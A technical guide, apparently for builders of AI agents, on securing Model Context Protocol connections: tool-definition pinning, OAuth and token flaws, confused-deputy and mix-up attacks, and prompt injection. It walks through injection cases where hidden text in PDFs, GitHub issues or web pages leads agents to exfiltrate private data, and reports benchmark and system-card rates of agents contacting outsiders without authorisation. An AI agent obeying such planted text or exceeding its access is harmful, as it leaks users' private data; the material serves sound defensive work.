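The host has to write the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, or a harmless reordering will look like a change. It should also keep the full text, because a hash can't show what changed. The hash should include annotations, which are hints about a tool, because they affect the model's choices. For example, a publisher sets `readOnlyHint` to declare that a tool changes nothing. In one of the WebMCP tests, setting that hint on a tool with a businesslike name was enough to make the models call it 87% of the time, although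 a similar attack in a broader test succeeded only 6% of the time.

3. **Compare at each refresh.** Whenever the host fetches the list again, it computes new fingerprints before the model reads anything. A new tool from an approved server has no stored fingerprint, so the host should treat it as unapproved. Otherwise, the operator could leave the approved word counter alone and put the malicious instructions in a second tool.

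4. **Ask again if something changed.** The host withholds the changed tool and shows the user the old and new text with the differences marked. If it only reports that a tool has been updated, most users will approve without reading. In a company, an administrator can review the change once for everyone.

Honest publishers also improve their descriptions, so this will sometimes interrupt work unnecessarily. Huang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which nobody can alter a registered definition and any change needs a new registration. That would give the user fewer surprises but slow down corrections, including security fixes.

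Pinning also can't fix a bad first approval. If the word counter's description was malicious when the user accepted it, the fingerprint will match the malicious text every time.

### What the cache setting adds

Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the host may reuse a tool list until its `ttlMs` runs out, which takes an hour if the value is 3,600,000. A new description can reach the model only when the host fetches the list again, so that is a good time for the builder to compare it with the approved one.

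But `ttlMs` is a cache setting and doesn't protect a definition from changes. The server's operator chooses the value, which doesn't show whether the next list will match the approved one. A host that follows the setting but never compares fingerprints will load a poisoned description as soon as the old copy expires. A long cache time also doesn't stop the operator from changing the server's code at any moment.

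A server can list different tools for different accounts, so the host should store fingerprints separately for each account. An administrator who reviews the tools for a company through a test account may also see different definitions from the ones employees get, and a malicious operator could cause this deliberately.

### What an unchanged definition cannot show

A fingerprint covers only the text that describes a tool, so the operator can change the code behind it without changing the fingerprint. Pinning the definition would not have caught the change in postmark-mcp, because a tool that sends an email and one that also sends a hidden copy can have the same description and inputs.

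If a server runs on the user's own computer, the host can also pin its package by recording the exact version and hash and refusing automatic updates. That would have kept users on an earlier version of postmark-mcp until someone decided to upgrade. The server's dependencies need to be pinned too, or a malicious update can arrive through one of them.

A publisher's signature doesn't solve the problem either. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a host can verify every release against the publisher's key without learning anything about what the code does with the data it receives. If the package contains a hidden routine, the signature covers that too. Testing the code beforehand helps, but a routine can stay inactive until the test is over. Local servers also tend to run for a whole session, so one process may receive the inputs of all sixty calls.

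*Weighing the Envelope* mentions TRUSTDESC, a method that generates a tool's description from its code and ignores the publisher's text. This would remove instructions planted in the description and reveal some undeclared behaviour, but it requires access to the code. With a remote server such as CiteShelf's, the user must rely on the operator's account of what code is running, and that code can change between calls.

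## Connecting to a service and granting it access

Before CiteShelf can add a paper to a user's library, it must identify the user the assistant is acting for and confirm that they have agreed. The host handles both through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without receiving their password. The host may have to do this before it can inspect the tool definitions, because a server can refuse a `tools/list` request without an access token.

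Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and sets out an OAuth procedure for remote servers that use it. Local servers take their credentials from the computer they run on.

### From an address to an access token

An authorisation server signs users in and issues tokens. CiteShelf may run its own or rely on another company's. The host doesn't know which one to use, so it sends CiteShelf an ordinary request without a token and gets a refusal:

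```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://citeshelf.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="library:read"
```

This reply gives the host what it needs to continue:

1. The host fetches the file at the `resource_metadata` address, which lists the authorisation servers that CiteShelf accepts.
2. The host picks one and fetches its metadata. This contains the addresses of its sign-in page and token service, and the name it goes by, called the issuer.
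3. The host identifies itself. In the method MCP now prefers, it gives a web address as its ID, and the authorisation server fetches a small file from there with the host's name and the addresses where it can receive replies.
4. The host creates a random secret. It then opens the user's browser at the sign-in page and passes along a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and, in a field called `resource`, CiteShelf's address.
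5. The user signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the host with a code.
6. The host sends the code and the secret to the token service, which checks the secret against the hash from step 4. Someone who has stolen only the code can't use it.
7. The token service returns an access token, which the host attaches to every request it sends to CiteShelf. It may also return a refresh token, which the host can exchange for new access tokens later.

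### Where a person is needed

The user has to act only in step 5, though they may need to create a CiteShelf account first, and software does the rest. Step 3 saves the developer from registering the host by hand with every service, so an agent can connect to services its developer hadn't heard of. Refresh tokens save the user from signing in again.

Companies can automate the consent step too. According to *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026), an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization came out on 18 June 2026. It lets a company's identity provider, the system that employees sign in with, grant access to all the servers the company has approved. An agent can also use its own credentials to get a token without any user involved.

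The consent page protects CiteShelf's users from programs that request access to their accounts, but it doesn't protect anyone from CiteShelf. The operator of CiteShelf Sync, the malicious imitation, can run an authorisation server with a normal consent page. The operator can also leave authorisation out, and then the host can start sending references without the user seeing a page where they could refuse. A builder who wants a person to approve each new service has to build that approval step into the host.

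The host also takes a risk before the user sees anything, because in steps 1 and 2 it fetches addresses that a stranger's server supplied. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply an address inside the host's own network. On a cloud machine, for example, a request to 169.254.169.254 can return the machine's credentials, and an error message may then pass part of the reply to the attacker. A host that runs in a data centre should refuse private addresses, including those reached through redirects. It should also check the sign-in address, because one that begins with `javascript:` could run code inside the host application instead of opening a page.

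These checks matter more when an agent finds its own tools. A person who connects five well-known services exposes the host to five operators, but an agent that tries every promising search result exposes it to anyone who can publish a service that looks promising.

### Scopes wider than the task

If CiteShelf's refusal lists the scopes the request needs, the host should ask for those. Otherwise, under MCP, it should ask for every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the file from step 1. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but publishing every possible scope there is a common mistake, according to the security guidance. If CiteShelf makes that mistake, our assistant could get permission to delete the whole library when it only needs to add references.

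Model Context Protocol justifies this fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose host can't interpret each service's scopes, so the user and the authorisation server should decide which to grant. But someone who wants sixty references saved has little reason to study a list of twelve permissions. The same guidance warns that some users will decline when the list is too long.

A better design starts small. If the assistant has only `library:read` and calls `add_reference`, CiteShelf can return a 403 error that names the missing scope. The host sends the user back to the consent page and then retries the call. MCP calls this step-up authorisation. So that the user doesn't lose earlier permissions, the host asks for the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before:

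```text
Day 1, read the library:     library:read
Day 1, add sixty papers:     library:read library:write
Day 9, remove a duplicate:   library:read library:write library:delete
```

The assistant gains permissions over time and keeps them all. By day 10, it can delete references even during a task that only involves reading, so an attacker who hides an instruction in a PDF could do more damage. A builder can avoid this by getting a new token for each task, limited to the permissions that task needs, though this means more visits to the consent page.

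Scopes are also coarse. They limit what kind of action the assistant can take, but `library:write` usually covers every reference in the library, not just the sixty new ones.

### Tokens that reach the wrong service

MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Suppose the assistant is connected to CiteShelf and to a malicious word counter, and both accept tokens from the same authorisation server. If CiteShelf doesn't check which service a token was meant for, the word counter's operator can take the token the assistant sends and use it at CiteShelf.

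The `resource` field is meant to prevent this. The host names the intended recipient in the field when it sends the user to sign in and again when it exchanges the code, so that the authorisation server can limit the token to that recipient. CiteShelf must then reject any token meant for another service. But the host has to send the field even to authorisation servers that don't support it, so a builder can't assume a token is limited just because the host sent the field. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, points out that MCP has required the field since June 2025. Developers still often leave out both the field and the receiving service's check.

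Honest servers can also misuse tokens by forwarding them. Suppose CiteShelf keeps PDFs with a separate storage company, and its MCP server passes the host's token on to that company. The storage company's logs may then show the wrong sender, which makes it hard to investigate a theft. Anyone who has stolen such a token can use CiteShelf's server as a relay to get data out. MCP forbids this forwarding, known as token passthrough, and CiteShelf should use a separate token for the storage company.

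### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

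An MCP server that connects agents to another company's service can make a similar mistake. Suppose an invented server called DraftLink gives agents access to the cloud storage where the user keeps manuscripts. The storage company knows DraftLink by a single client ID, whichever agent is using it. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user connects the assistant through DraftLink and approves access on the storage company's consent page. The storage company leaves a cookie in the browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
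2. The attacker registers a program with DraftLink and gives the attacker's own address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorisation request for this program.
4. When the user clicks the link, the storage company recognises its cookie and DraftLink's ID, so it skips the consent page.
5. DraftLink sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now read the manuscripts.

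The attack fails if DraftLink itself asks the user for consent. MCP requires such a server to show its own consent page for each new program before contacting the storage company. The page must show the program's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the code.

An agent can also become a confused deputy. Injected text can make it misuse access that the user granted for something else, and every token check will still succeed.

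### Codes sent to the wrong authorisation server

An agent that connects to many services uses many authorisation servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the host to send them an authorisation code that a legitimate server issued.

Suppose the user agrees to connect CiteShelf Sync. Its authorisation server redirects the browser to the real CiteShelf's sign-in page. The user approves, and the real CiteShelf sends a code to the host. But the host's records list CiteShelf Sync as the service it is connecting to, so the host sends the code to CiteShelf Sync's token address. The attacker then exchanges the code for a token at the real CiteShelf. The secret from step 4 doesn't prevent this, because the host sends it along with the code.

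According to Model Context Protocol, the attack is a bigger problem for MCP than for most uses of OAuth because a single host typically connects to many servers. Version 2026-07-28 therefore introduced an issuer check. Before opening the browser, the host records the issuer name from the metadata in step 2. The authorisation server should include its own name in the `iss` field of its reply. If the names differ by even one character, the host must reject the reply and not send the code anywhere.

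The attack still works if the real CiteShelf doesn't send the `iss` field, which MCP recommends but doesn't require. The host rejects a reply without `iss` only if the metadata in step 2 contained a declaration that the field would be sent, and an attacker will leave that declaration out. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version.

### Other changes to authorisation in July 2026

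According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a host must now store the credentials it gets from each authorisation server separately and never use them with another server. If CiteShelf moves to a new authorisation server, the host has to register again.

The July version also deprecates dynamic client registration, in which a host sends its details to an authorisation server and immediately gets an ID. Under the new deprecation policy, this method will remain in the protocol until at least late July 2027. Its replacement is the web address in step 3, which ties a host to a domain, so a service can decide to accept only hosts from domains it trusts. This doesn't by itself stop the attack on DraftLink, because an attacker can publish the necessary file on their own domain.

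With the new method, another program on the user's computer can also impersonate the host. A desktop host usually receives its code at a local address. The other program can give the real host's web address as its ID and listen for the code at its own local address. The consent page then shows the real host's name, so the user is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

### Identifiers that the model can see

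In the July version, identifiers replaced session numbers. These identifiers, such as the one for the "Literature review" collection, are in the model's context, so injected text can make the model reveal one or use a different one. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an identifier planted or read this way is a valid credential.

That is true only if the server is badly built. MCP forbids servers to accept an identifier as proof of identity, and recommends storing each identifier with the user ID from the verified token. If CiteShelf does this, an attacker who steals the identifier can't use it, because the attacker's token belongs to a different user. But every developer now has to build this check, and Backslash Security, a security vendor, expects them to do it inconsistently.

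The check also doesn't help if the user is allowed to use the planted identifier. A sentence in a PDF might contain the identifier of a collection that the attacker has opened to everyone, and the assistant could then save the sixty references there with a valid token. A host can catch this by recording the identifiers each server returns and asking the user before making a call that uses any other identifier.

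*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, raises a related problem with data that a server gives to the host and later gets back. When a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server can store its progress in a field called `requestState`, which the host returns with the user's answer. In the illustrative example published with the release candidate, the tool asks whether to delete three files, and the field lists them in an encoding that anyone can read and edit. If a developer copied the example without adding a signature or checking permissions, a malicious client could change the list and delete someone else's files.

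Zavodchik and colleagues also warn that servers should not trust the `_meta` block. Nothing in it is signed, so a client could add a line that falsely identifies it as an administrator.

### Connecting to a local server means running a program

A host connects to a local server by starting a program on the user's computer. It takes the launch command from a configuration file:

```json
{
  "command": "npx",
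  "args": ["-y", "citeshelf-mcp-server@1.4.2"]
}
```

This command downloads a package and runs it. Unless the host confines it, the program can do anything the host can, including reading files unrelated to references. No access token is involved, so scopes can't limit what the program does.

If a host offers one-click installation, MCP requires it to show the user the complete command and ask for approval. MCP also recommends running the program in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. The sandbox is the stronger protection, because a user can't tell from the command what the program does.

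### The dispute over launch commands

In April 2026, researchers at OX Security reported that they could run commands of their choice on other people's machines through MCP. They started with GPT Researcher, an application that let users enter the launch command for an MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the application's server ran any command entered there, even one that didn't start an MCP server, although the user then saw an error message.

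In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security's researchers traced this behaviour to Anthropic's official software kits for MCP. They say they ran commands on six live services, and they list ten affected products, three of them marked as patched. They also placed a test entry in 9 of 11 MCP registries.

Anthropic told the researchers that this was expected behaviour. In the reply quoted by ITPro, it said there was no valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later changed its security policy to advise caution with local servers, but still held developers responsible for securing their own code.

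Anthropic has a point, because a protocol that starts local programs has to run a command, and a software kit can't distinguish programs the user wants from ones they don't. But its argument depends on the machine's owner seeing the change and being able to refuse it. In six of the ten products on the list, an attacker could enter the command through the product's own interface, and the server's owner had no chance to refuse. At least four of those six didn't require the attacker to log in. In Windsurf, a programming tool, injected text could cause a command to run without any action by the user. The researchers also call Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but attacks on those require some action by the user, so Anthropic's argument is stronger there.

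OX Security wants Anthropic to build a list of permitted commands into its software kits to protect every product that uses them. But OX's own researchers got around such a list in a product called Upsonic through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`. A list that permits `npx` permits almost anything, because `npx` can run any package. A useful list would have to name exact packages and versions.

The estimate of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is an upper limit, and the researchers tested only a tiny fraction of that number. A machine with the software kit installed is at risk only if an outsider can influence its launch commands, and neither the estimate nor the count of 150 million downloads measures how many machines meet that condition.

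### What credentials servers ask for

Many servers don't use OAuth. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report from the security company Astrix, found that 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials but only 8.5% use OAuth. About 53% rely on static credentials such as API keys, which usually stay valid until someone replaces them. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts.

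Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many of the services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so the user has to give the MCP server a key. A thief can use a stolen key for months, long after a short-lived access token would have expired.

Skverer's team collected README files, the introductory documents in code repositories, from 5,205 GitHub projects and had a language model read them. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, so the study's percentages probably describe around 3,600 servers, not the 5,200 in its title. The model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. Even if all of those used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common, at 53% compared with about 35% for OAuth.

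The study shows what developers of fairly popular projects told users to supply in 2025, but not how many people use each server or how they store their keys. It also provides little evidence about commercial services such as CiteShelf, whose code is not on GitHub. Astrix sells products for managing credentials, so it benefits from alarming results, but the main finding doesn't depend on the uncertain cases.

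### Exposed and vulnerable servers

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 MCP services that anyone could reach on 28 April 2026, at 8,758 internet addresses (*MCP Servers on the Internet*). Of the services, 687 offered control over a system, for example by running commands, and 1,776 offered data and knowledge, in some cases through direct database queries.

A service can be reachable and still be protected. CiteShelf's server has to be on the internet, so the count would include it even if it checked every token. The count also leaves out servers inside company networks. Knostic came closer to measuring protection when it checked 119 of 1,862 exposed servers by hand and found that all 119 listed their tools without requiring credentials. However, a server can list its tools publicly and still require a token to call them.

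Censys also found that 89.4% of the services used the March 2025 version of the protocol, which predates the rule that tokens must name their recipient. This figure may make the servers look more outdated than they are, because before July 2026 the version depended partly on which one the client requested. The scanner's request could therefore have affected the result.

OAuth can't make up for flaws in the server itself. Akamai used an AI-supported tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers and described vulnerabilities in three:

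- Apache Pinot's server, when set up for remote use, accepted requests from anyone who could reach it and ran any database query that began with `SELECT`. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, which develops the server, has since added OAuth as an option.
- Apache Doris's server checked the user's token and the query, but not the database name that it placed in front of the query. An attacker with access to a connected client could put commands there. The developers have fixed this.
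- A search tool in Alibaba's RDS server could give strangers the structure of a company's database tables. Alibaba decided not to change it.

The Pinot server was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it had its own access to the database and used that access for anyone who connected. Akamai presents the three cases as examples of a wider problem but doesn't say how many of the 300 servers had flaws, so the result doesn't show that only 1% of them did.

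Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% of MCP server repositories have an exploitable vulnerability, based on more than 19,000 repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities its AI system flagged were exploitable, so a builder who scans a server with a similar tool should expect many false alarms and have someone check the results.

The US National Security Agency published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on 20 May 2026. The guidance calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI services, and the law firm Reed Smith summarises its main warning as adoption running ahead of security. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the weaknesses the guidance describes include weak access controls, poor approval procedures, gaps in how systems manage tokens over their lifetime, and limited logging. The guidance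 is expert judgement and doesn't show how common each weakness is. It came out two months before the July version of MCP, which tightened token handling but still leaves approval to the host.

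## How an agent is led to connections its user did not want

An agent can send data to the wrong place even when none of the servers it uses is malicious and every access token is valid. Text it reads during a task can steer it towards a service the user never asked for, and sometimes it connects to one without any outside influence.

### What a sentence in a paper can do

Text in a paper can lead an agent to search for a tool that the task doesn't need. For example, a PDF might contain a line in white text claiming that anyone who cites the paper must first run their references through an online checking service. The user didn't ask for any checks, but checking references sounds like something a careful researcher would do, so the agent may look for such a service. If it has access to an open registry, it may send the user's reference list to a stranger.

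Text the assistant reads can also influence a search it has to make anyway. The assistant needs an export tool, and a web guide to formatting literature reviews might recommend one by name. The assistant then puts that name in its query, and the registry correctly ranks that service first. An unusual phrase can have the same effect if the assistant repeats it in its query and only one tool's description contains it.

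If a connection is already open, injected text can misuse it without the assistant having to search for a tool. The assistant becomes a confused deputy, using its legitimate access to serve an attacker. For example, the text can make it save references in a CiteShelf collection that outsiders can read.

Someone who checks the host's log afterwards has a fair chance of noticing the needless search, since the user never mentioned checking references. They can also compare each call to CiteShelf with the user's request. The recommended export tool is harder to question, because the user wanted an export tool and got one. The log shows the query and the result but may not show that the query's wording came from a web guide.

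### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". The three abilities are:

- access to private data, such as unpublished manuscripts
- exposure to untrusted content, such as papers by strangers
- a way to send data out, such as a tool that posts to a website

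An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent can access that data, reads untrusted content containing the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft but not other damage. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete a whole library if injected text leads it to.

Many tools can send data out even if they aren't described that way. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can do this, because the stolen text can be part of the URL. Data can also leak when a tool loads an image or shows a link that the user clicks. Some tools have all three abilities by themselves. An email tool, for example, reads private messages, receives text from anyone who knows the email address, and sends mail.

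Willison complains that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. When researchers showed that a single company's product leaked data, the company usually fixed it by blocking the route the data took out. No company can do that when a user has combined tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises users to avoid having all three abilities at once. He was writing for people who choose their own tools, but an agent that finds tools combines them for the user, after the user has stopped paying attention.

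### How discovery adds the missing element

Suppose a university reviews the research assistant before letting staff use it. The assistant can read the sixty PDFs that the user uploads. It can also read, but not change, the user's manuscripts through DraftLink, the server that connects to their cloud storage. It has no web browser, and the host doesn't load images or show clickable links in its answers. The reviewer finds that the assistant has access to private data and untrusted content but no way to send data out, and approves it, which is reasonable given the tools listed.

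Then a user asks for the review as a formatted document, and the host lets the assistant search an outside registry for an export tool.

| Stage | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | Manuscripts | Papers | None |
| Registry search | Manuscripts | Papers and registry entries | The search text |
| Export service connected | Manuscripts | Papers, registry entries and tool definitions | The search text and anything sent for export |

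The assistant can leak data before it connects to any tool, because the operators of the registries it searches can read its queries. A hidden instruction could make it include a sentence from a manuscript in a query. The attacker would have to run one of those registries or see its logs, so few attackers could use this route, but a reviewer who considered only leaks through tools would miss it.

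The export service opens a much wider channel for leaking data. Suppose the service is legitimate and popular, and can email the finished document to co-authors. A hidden line in one of the papers tells the assistant to add another address and attach the user's latest draft as an appendix. The assistant reads the draft through DraftLink, adds it to the document and has the export service send it. A stranger then receives the unpublished manuscript, even though DraftLink answered a permitted request and the export service worked as advertised.

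Asking the user to approve the export service may not help much. The approval box describes only that service, so the user will probably judge whether it looks like a decent export tool. The danger comes from combining it with DraftLink and the papers. Closing the DraftLink connection first doesn't solve the problem either, because any manuscript the assistant has already read is still in its context.

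An agent can gain any of the three abilities later, by connecting to a new service. For example, an assistant that reads public papers and posts summaries to a website has no private data to leak until it connects to the user's CiteShelf library. A reviewer therefore has to check what the agent can add as well as what it starts with. If the agent already has two of the three abilities and can connect to new services, the safe assumption is that it has all three.

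### Leaks through honest tools

In the best-known demonstration, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs needed only one connector, GitHub's official MCP server, which linked Claude Desktop to a GitHub account. The account had a public repository (a project folder that anyone can see) and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent.

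The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public project. The leaked details about the made-up user included a salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server worked as designed, and its tool definitions contained nothing malicious, so this was not a case of tool poisoning. For the same reason, Invariant Labs argues that GitHub couldn't fix the problem in the server alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs sells software that detects such leaks, so it had a reason to make the case sound alarming. Newer models are harder to fool than the 2025 model used here, but an account that mixes public and private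 projects still gives an agent all three abilities.

A case involving Google's programming tool Antigravity comes closer to discovery. PromptArmor, a security company, showed that a web page posing as an integration guide could use instructions in one-pixel type to make Gemini collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. As Willison recounts in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025), Gemini then used a second agent that operates a web browser to send the data to a malicious site. Nobody had set up a connection to that site, and the agent didn't need one because it had a general-purpose browser. A builder who restricts MCP connections but leaves the agent a browser therefore still gives it access to most of the internet.

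Attackers can also use injected text to exploit flaws in legitimate tools. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in a server that Anthropic maintains for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. An attacker could exploit them through text the assistant reads, such as a project's introductory file or a web page. In one, the server ignored a setting meant to confine it to a single repository. With the Git server alone, an attacker could make the assistant delete files or read private ones into its context. If the assistant also had a tool for writing files, the attacker could run programs on the user's computer.

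A security team could test the Git server, decide that the remaining risk was tolerable, and be wrong as soon as an agent also connected a file tool, even if the file tool had no flaw of its own. Cyata recommends checking which servers run together, which is difficult when the set of servers can change during a task.

Cyata first reported the problem on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic committed a fix on 17 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* says versions released before 8 December are affected, while Cyata tells users to install version 2025.12.18 or later. Following Cyata's later date makes sense.

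### AgentDojo and the move to stronger attacks

For about two years, researchers have measured this kind of attack with a benchmark called AgentDojo, which simulates office software, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread email, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's writing normally would, such as in the body of an email. A program then checks whether, for example, money was moved or a message was sent, so no language model has to judge the result.

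*AgentDojo* (2024) describes the original version of the benchmark, which had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Its developers called the attacks "relatively simple". The benchmark seems to have grown since, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

Those ready-made attacks are now too weak to be a useful test of a hardened model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a study by the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. After the researchers retrained two small models to resist injection, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked as known weak spots.

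The same study gives buyers reason to be cautious when a supplier says it has tested an agent against thousands of attacks. The researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. In the worst case for each, new attacks hijacked the first copy in 19 of the 40 tasks and the second in 11. Most of the larger collection apparently repeated the same few tricks in different words. Forty tasks is a small test, but the pattern appeared in three of the four setups, so a buyer should ask how many different techniques a supplier has tried.

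*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to the user.

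Attacks were in some ways easier in this competition than in real life, because attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant pace until the end, which suggests that the participants had not run out of ideas.

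### What current models achieve

Companies now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The table shows three tests from 2026, each with an earlier and a later model from the same company. Attack sets and scoring differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
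| Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan test in Anthropic's card, success after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, supplied 1,810 attacks that had worked in its contests. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. One of the dropped tests was called "Connectors", and connectors are what this kind of agent adds.

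TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the Sol figure of 3.77% for instructions that came through a document or tool, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat, a difference of roughly 75 times. The figures for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

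All three rows show a large improvement within a few months. The second row also shows why a builder should ask how many attempts the attacker was allowed for each percentage. An attacker can put a different version of the text in each of fifteen papers and needs only one to work.

Earlier cards report tests with many more attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in an application with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try. By the 200th try, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 tries. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and a builder can't tell from the average whether their own agent will face the easier or harder ones.

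The success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of tries. The same attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a web browser without safeguards, the rate was about 31%.

Opus 5 then had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result in what had been the weakest setting, though safeguards in Anthropic's own software may explain part of the difference. The true share of vulnerable scenarios could still plausibly be about 2%, and at that rate an agent that reads strangers' web pages all day would run into some of them.

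Security companies keep finding attacks that work. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, shortly before Opus 5 came out. Their targets included Claude's browser extension and an agent's stored memory. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so independent tests should carry more weight.

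### Whether any test includes discovery

As their developers describe them, none of these tests lets an agent search a registry and connect to a service it didn't start with. AgentDojo gives the agent a defined set of functions. In the competition, each scenario came with its own tools, and the attacker controlled one passage of text near the end of a conversation that had already taken place. The system cards describe tests of coding, tool use and computer use, but no test in which the agent adds a connector.

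AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has longer tasks that require the agent to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from third parties. This makes it more realistic than AgentDojo, because an agent can't pass by ignoring everything it reads. Its tasks cover shopping, GitHub and everyday life, but *StepGuard* (2026) doesn't mention tool discovery in its description of the benchmark.

One of OpenAI's tests comes somewhat closer, though it involved no new service or access token. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board that the user hadn't mentioned, with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. The designers made sure that the agents would find the board, so the test shows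 what agents do with a channel they come across but not how often they look for one.

Builders can't multiply published rates to estimate how often planted text will lead an agent to find and connect to a malicious tool. Tests of tool-selection attacks measure how often a model picks a malicious tool once the search has begun, and injection tests measure how often planted text triggers an action with tools the agent already has. A model trained to resist planted orders, such as an order to forward private email, may well accept a much milder suggestion to look for an export tool, particularly when the user has just asked for an exported document. Builders can find out how often this happens by testing the actual agent against a private registry containing a harmless decoy service, with recommendations for it planted in some of the documents the agent reads.

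### Unwanted connections without an attacker

Agents also contact outsiders when nobody has tried to trick them. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. In the tests for unauthorised communication with outsiders, GPT-5.6 Sol made this mistake 12.9% of the time, and Astra 1.7%.

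Users normally get a version with instructions on when to stop and ask for approval. Those instructions lowered these rates to 8.4% and 1.4%, but they made no real difference to Astra's rate of leaking private data, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary office work should produce fewer.

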